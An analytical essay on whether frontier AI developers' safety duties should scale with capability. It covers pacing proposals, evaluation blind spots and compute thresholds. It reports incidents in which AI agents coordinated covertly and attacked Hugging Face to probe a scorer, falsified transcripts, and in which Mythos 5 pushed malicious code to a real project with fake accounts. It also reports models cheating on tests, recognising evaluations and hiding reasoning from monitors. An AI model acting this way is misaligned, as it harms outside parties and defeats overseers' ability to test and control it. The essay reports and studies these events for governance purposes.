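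Collman and colleagues give several reasons to expect such gaps. A model might help someone make a pathogen because it has an expert's practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is good at planning and delegating. So there may be no minimum set of abilities for a threshold to describe. Capabilities also tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one too. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its policy at the time, saying the danger was not well enough understood. The reviewers did not accept that reason, though they would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated figure.

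They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the amount of risk they are willing to accept, as NASA often does for its missions. They accept that the numbers might be guesses, which the companies could improve. A company would have to stop if its estimated risk exceeded the expected benefits.

A better safety framework could meet these demands, but the argument departs from a capability-scaled duty when it reaches superintelligence. Collman and colleagues do not expect engineers at AI companies to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. If they are right, a developer cannot meet a duty to make such a system safe, and the only acceptable course is not to build it. MIRI has proposed an international agreement, known as Plan S, to limit AI development. This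 position still holds that capability determines what a developer owes, but past some level the developer must not build the system, however careful it is.

Events since 2025 support some of the criticism. The reviewers thought OpenAI's promise to halt was weak because the company could continue "safety-enhancing" work. OpenAI has rewritten that passage, but in August 2026 it again continued some development of a model that might be Critical, under tighter controls. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause. None of this shows that safeguards against superintelligence are impossible, which is the claim a permanent cap depends on.

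Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the case for stopping. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing. He thus accepts part of Amodei's point about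 rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about China because America has about nine times as much computing power for AI.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether safeguards can work. Someone who gives them a 99.9 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligent system and someone who gives them a 10 per cent chance will reasonably want different rules, and neither has a record of such systems to support their estimate. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution when everyone could die, but it is not a basis for choosing the level of capability at which the cap should start.

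### Limiting the speed

Slower progress is a milder form of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

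Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

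In November, Anthropic's CEO set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them for Newsweek.

| Principle | What the law would require | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment by the company, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins |
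| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed third party, with government power to block | Before release, and for internal training and use |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access that an employee has | As long as the company is at the frontier |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model to improve its successors | When a model is significantly more capable |
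| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security | When a model reaches certain capability thresholds |

Most of this is compatible with a capability-scaled duty. The pacing principle is close to a company's safety framework with the force of law, and the embedded evaluators resemble the company-wide oversight that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Amodei had already proposed letting the government block releases, and he would now extend that power to models that a company trains and uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as opposing any weakening of liability, so the sliding standard of reasonable care would remain.

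Capability still triggers the speed limit, but the developer's duty is to wait. A company with excellent safeguards has to wait as long as a company with poor ones, unless an agency lengthens the period. This is practical because a regulator can count days more easily than it can judge a safety argument. But someone must still decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and a company could make many small improvements and describe none of them as significant.

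Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Such a wait delays progress by less than its length, because staff can keep working with the older model. If building a new model takes 100 days at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research, the next three models would take 50, 25 and 12.5 days. With a 14-day wait before each upgrade, they would take 57, 32 and 19.5 days. Each wait adds seven days, so a fixed wait slows research proportionally more as research gets faster. It lengthens a 50-day project by 14 per cent and a 12.5-day project by 56 per cent.

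Lifland estimated the effect with a more detailed model. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

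In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost insultingly short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits, so that six waits would add 84 days. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Amodei would presumably reject the premise, since he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. On that view, a short wait is a way to practise, which Lifland agrees has some value.

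The pacing principle has a separate weakness. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under pressure to let companies continue might approve weak arguments, and companies would then go on as before with the auditors' approval. The same problem applies to any duty that demands safeguards in proportion to capability, once nobody can demonstrate the required safeguards.

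Limiting the computing used for research would avoid such judgements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing, have an independent auditor check the figures, and use no more than 15 per cent of it to make AI more capable. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay runaway improvement by about a year. But the cap would restrict research less as a company bought more chips. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for such research before the change. Once its total computing had grown a little more than fourfold, 15 per cent of the new total would equal 64 per cent of the old one.

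The limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI draft could mean a waiting period, a cap on computing or something else, and the difference matters a great deal. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, so its opponents attack measures that its supporters do not want. The supporters do seem to want different things. Ball signed an open letter in favour of pacing, but he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Lifland, by contrast, wants many years of slow progress.

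They would also need an agreed way to measure the speed. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that a limit based on it would have drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, such as how to solve scientific problems.

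## Can capability be measured in time to trigger a duty?

A developer can measure pretraining loss while a model is still training, but most capability thresholds depend on what people could get the finished model to do, which takes longer to establish. If the developer discovers late that a model has crossed a threshold, its extra duty begins when the model is already dangerous.

### Why a test can read low

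Tests may understate what a model can do. The model may need better instructions, more tools or more computing power, and attackers have more time than testers to find the right combination. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plotted their progress against the tokens spent, so readers could see what a lower limit would have missed. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

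The number of attempts also affects the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. It has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten test runs in a row (0.9¹⁰). If it does, the testers might conclude that it lacks the ability, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, leaving little room for a better model to score higher. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. The Decoder reports that when METR tested Mythos Preview, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR stopped giving precise estimates above that length.

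When capability tests saturate, developers fall back on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

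Even an unsaturated test may not rank tasks by how difficult models find them. The security company Irregular grades its hacking challenges from Easy to Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of Easy challenges, 15 per cent of Medium ones and 17 per cent of Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 63, 30 and 39 per cent, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. So a developer can't safely assume that a model that fails most Medium challenges will do even worse on Hard ones.

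A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it could. Running the test again would not help much, since every run could have the same bias. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists four limitations of its assessment of misalignment:

- models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes
- capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale
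- models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes
- misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects

Anthropic still considered strong hidden capabilities unlikely. The second limitation is a particular problem for a threshold, because a developer that plans safeguards from the last model's results assumes the next model will be only somewhat better.

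Reading a model's written reasoning can help testers find deliberate underperformance. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped METR judge that the model was probably not holding back. The review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But this check depends on how much the reasoning reveals, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

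A model can also improve after the test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Some of that gain could be luck, because with so few attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed six or more times out of ten about one time in twenty. But customers can connect a model to new tools, and anyone with the weights can train it further, so a single test before release is not enough.

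### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it called highly persistent. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on a shared system.

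METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked than in stealing the answers. They could already produce the hidden data but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

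OpenAI's chief scientist said the company left the unreleased model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's capability. This mistake is easy to make in testing, because a developer has to decide how secure a test should be before it knows the result. It would be safer to secure each test against the most capable model the developer could plausibly have built.

The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent alone would not measure that ability. If a company's customers will run hundreds of agents at once, its evaluations need to cover groups as well.

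The investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

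Sometimes a developer has the evidence but has not looked at it. An Anthropic model first gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation in April, and by the company's account nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. A duty to test would have helped little here unless it also required the developer to read the results promptly.

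### An outside check on Astra

In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This was part of its evidence for rating Astra Critical. In December, the UK institute published a separate test of whether models could break into a whole network.

The simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The AI Security Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It had stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

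| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

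The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring capability but means the results do not describe what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing defenders matter more for the rating, because a well-defended company would normally have people looking for intruders.

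A model can reach the Critical threshold by exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's tests mainly address the first route and the institute's the second. Together they make the rating hard to dismiss, although no single test covered a full attack on a defended company.

The institute had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it over four days in November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model, so an outside test can finish in time if the testers already have a suitable network. But a network may not stay suitable for long. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected this one "to hold for a lot longer". Sol failed in all of its attempts, while Astra succeeded in all the attempts it completed, so a regulator that watched only for complete break-ins would have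 had no warning before Astra.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also covers the pace of progress, so the company can meet it even if a model does not. Anthropic concluded in November that this had happened. The table lists Anthropic's and METR's judgements through 2026.

| Date | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report, covering events to 15 July | AI has sped up research, but by less than a factor of two |
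| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus for investors | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | It has failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card (published test results) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
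| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner observes that this is compatible with the system card, which covers a single released model, while the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

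Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because much of its evidence, it told investors, comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark can show that a new model is unusually good only after people have done the research behind it. If the company waited for a clear trend, its extra duties would start late.

Anthropic's August judgement shows how close such decisions can be. In the private version of the Risk Report, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes it as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from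 the July models was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. With a threshold of two, the same evidence could put Anthropic well below or well above it.

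People also disagree about how much of the speed-up automation caused, and the threshold requires it to be plausibly responsible for much of it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers became faster would also buy more computing for their experiments. A share somewhat below half could still count as much of the speed-up, so this objection may not change whether the threshold is met.

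Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) why doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Progress comes partly from extra training compute, so if that grows at its usual rate, research methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to those methods, and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. A duty that starts when overall progress doubles may therefore start well after AI has transformed the research itself.

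Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026). The redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but the company could still show the forecasts to a regulator. A legal duty based on forecasts would require someone outside the company to see them.

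### Acting before the evidence is complete

A company can respond to this uncertainty by acting once it can no longer rule a capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. This protects people when a test underestimates a capability, but it causes some false alarms. It becomes less useful as tests saturate, because a saturated test can rule out very little. Eventually every new frontier model would trigger the duty. That might be acceptable for a basic precaution such as monitoring, but a compute threshold could then trigger the same precaution more easily.

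The cost of a false alarm depends on what a company must do when its model is flagged. Suppose companies release 20 models, 2 of them dangerous. A strict standard of proof flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones, while a cautious standard flags 99 per cent and 50 per cent. On average, the cautious standard flags 0.18 more dangerous models and 7.2 more safe ones. If each flagged model needs $40 million of safeguards, and safeguards on a dangerous model prevent $2 billion of harm, the cautious standard costs about $295 million more and prevents $360 million more harm. If each flagged model must instead be paused at a cost of $1 billion, the cautious standard costs about $7.4 billion more and prevents the same additional harm.

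On these figures, a developer should start monitoring on a weak suspicion but require stronger evidence before a long pause, unless the possible harm is much larger. Precautions can also harm people outside the company. Filters against biological weapons can block vaccine researchers, and limits on hacking help can keep a hospital from finding security flaws in its own systems. Staff who have seen several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

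An early-warning margin sets the alarm below the dangerous level of capability, to give the company time to prepare. The right margin depends on how fast capability is growing. In November 2025, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

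Suppose a company considers models dangerous once they can complete 16-hour tasks, and it needs six months to build safeguards. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, the company should start building when models reach about 9.5 hours. But if the true doubling time is 4.7 months, models will go from 9.5 hours to 16 in about three and a half months, and the safeguards will be two and a half months late. The company would have needed to start at 6.6 hours. Margins still help, but a company that bases them on an old trend may have much less time than it thinks.

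Outside testers make it harder for a company to interpret its own results too generously, though they depend on what the company lets them see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither. Reviews also take time. Almost four months after 15 July, METR published its view on whether Anthropic had crossed the research threshold by that date. A law could help by giving testers access during training and the right to publish their conclusions, but they would still need tests that are hard enough for the newest models.

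A timely trigger also achieves little if the safeguards do not run. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, before it was sure it needed them. For the next eleven months, its blocking filters were off in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the gap in the August report.

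Researchers could find out whether tests usually catch dangerous capabilities in time. After a developer places a frontier model below a threshold, independent teams could keep testing it for a year, with better tools and more computing power than the original testers had, and count how many such models turn out to be above the threshold. Developers could also train some models to hide a known ability and see whether outside testers find it. Anthropic could give a regulator its forecasts of research speed now and compare them with the measured pace a year later.

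A high rate of misses would be a strong reason to base the main duties on something known earlier, such as compute or research spending. A low rate would support capability thresholds but take a long time to establish. Even if none of the first 20 models turned out to be above its threshold, the true rate of misses could be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate there would be no misses among 20 models about one time in twenty. By the time researchers had followed 20 models for a year each, developers would probably be releasing much more capable ones.

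## Does capability track danger?

Even if a developer could measure every capability on time, scaling its duties with capability would make sense only if more capable models were usually more dangerous. A compute threshold also assumes that models trained with more compute are usually more capable.

### From compute to capability

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for measuring compute because it is known before training, usually rises with a model's capability, and can in principle be checked by outsiders. They wanted to use compute only to pick out the models that deserve closer evaluation. The results of that evaluation would determine the safeguards.

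Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, criticised compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger, older ones, and thought the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for lawmakers to rely on a fixed number. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports her view that this relationship is "neither stable nor monotonic", so more compute need not mean more risk.

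A compute threshold can work as a first filter even if compute is only loosely related to danger, as long as it seldom misses a dangerous model. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to do some extra testing, but a dangerous model below it may not be examined closely. Hooker's criticism therefore matters most if developers can build dangerous models with little compute.

Better training methods make that easier. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.6 × 10²³ in four years, after six halvings. Small developers may gain less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement between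 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps followers more directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 32-billion-weight model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples, produced mainly with the much larger R1, it solved 72.6 per cent. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model saw it twice, this training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1/6,500 of the EU's threshold, excluding the compute that went into R1.

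Computing done after training, such as o1's longer reasoning, can also replace some of the training. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but may need only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing when people use it. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews includes computing done after training.

Compute therefore seems better for identifying the first model with a new capability than for identifying the models that catch up later. The first model usually comes from a company with a lot of computing power. Followers can match it with less compute by using better methods and, often, the leader's outputs. Ansari likewise concludes that training compute is still a useful first screen but that regulation cannot rely on it alone.

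### How many models a fixed line catches

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

It is too early to judge that forecast, but the evidence so far fits it. The research organisation Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That number would have to grow by 42 to 94 per cent a year to end up within the forecast range. Bertuzzi's later report of tens of models is consistent with the forecast but too vague to confirm it. Many developers do not publish their compute, so any count depends partly on outsiders' estimates.

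To see why the number grows, suppose ten developers each train one model a year. In the first year, the largest model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each of the others uses half as much as the next larger one. Each developer's compute then quadruples every year.

| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Models using at least a tenth of the largest model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
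| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 7 | 4 |

By the fifth year, the lower line covers all ten developers, including one that uses 1/512 as much compute as the leader. That developer's model uses as much compute as the second-largest model did in the first year, and better methods have probably made it more capable than that earlier model. If the earlier model was dangerous enough to justify extra duties, this one probably is too, unless something other than its capability has made it safer.

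### Equal capability, unequal danger

Access, safeguards and targets' defences can all change the danger from a model without changing what it can do. Suppose a model can help with a serious cyberattack, and 10,000 people each want to use it for one attack. If the developer publishes the weights, all 10,000 can try. If the developer runs the model itself, behind a filter that stops 98 per cent of them, 200 can try. If it admits only vetted organisations and five criminals pass the vetting, five can try. If the targets also improve their defences so that only one attack in ten succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 with published weights, 20 with the filter and 0.5 with vetting.

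Anthropic's Mythos models have looser protections than its public Fable models, and the access rules for Mythos work partly like this vetting. Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, so a capability evaluation of that model would not show the difference in protections, but a stolen Mythos account would be worth more to a criminal than a stolen Fable account.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a model attacks only when asked. A model's disposition (what it tends to do) also matters, because a model that ignores the limits of its task can cause harm even if every user means well.

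### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a common kind of hacking exercise, in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

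In October, the institute published a longer analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, after editing the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. A simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

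After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A developer therefore can't establish how a model will behave during a long task just by asking it what would be wrong.

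Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Such reasoning may mislead a monitor that relies on the model's stated reasons.

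Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
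| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The attack rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but later models hardly ever attacked. If these figures reflect how the models would behave outside a test, training can greatly change a model's disposition without making it less capable.

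Anthropic's newer models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real improvement. The result for Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet.

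GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. When it did not complete an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. So did Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Sol, Astra and the newer Anthropic models mainly cited the harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's disposition might overcome the obstacles and complete the attack. The danger a model poses may therefore depend on both its disposition to try something harmful and its capability to succeed.

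The AI Security Institute has other evidence that a model's capability and its disposition to misbehave can vary separately. In July 2026, it reported that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, but it found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It thought that training details probably explained much of the difference in how often models cheated. It still makes sense for a capability threshold to trigger duties to contain and monitor a model, since a weak model with a bad disposition can do little damage. But the developer also has to test how the model behaves, and a good result should not excuse the developer from containing a model that may have recognised the test.

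### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also reduce danger by making a model less capable in one area. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

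Moonshot tested how often models could exploit real software flaws. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point gain over K3, or about a sixth.

According to Moonshot's Kimi site, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more training after the first phase. It solved more than twice as many of these tasks as K3, which supports counting later training towards a compute threshold, as California does.

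The cuts may not last once other people retrain the published model. In October, the AI Security Institute reported that a similar method, filtering the training data, was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training. Protein models differ greatly from a general-purpose model like Kimi, so this is only a reason for suspicion. Still, before publishing the weights, a developer that relies on such cuts should retrain its own model as an attacker might and measure how much of the lost skill returns.

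Moonshot's aim also explains why it might have considered 81 per cent acceptable. In the same test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent. The cuts brought K3.1 Pro below that score, which it would otherwise have exceeded. By this measure, someone who could already download DeepSeek's model would gain little from Moonshot's.

### When the capability is already available

Moonshot's aim is a form of marginal risk reasoning, since it concerns only the risk that the model adds. Added risk is harder for leading developers to judge, because open-weight models soon match much of what their own models can do. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well in its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A hacking ability that one company's customers get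 in January might therefore be available to anyone by August.

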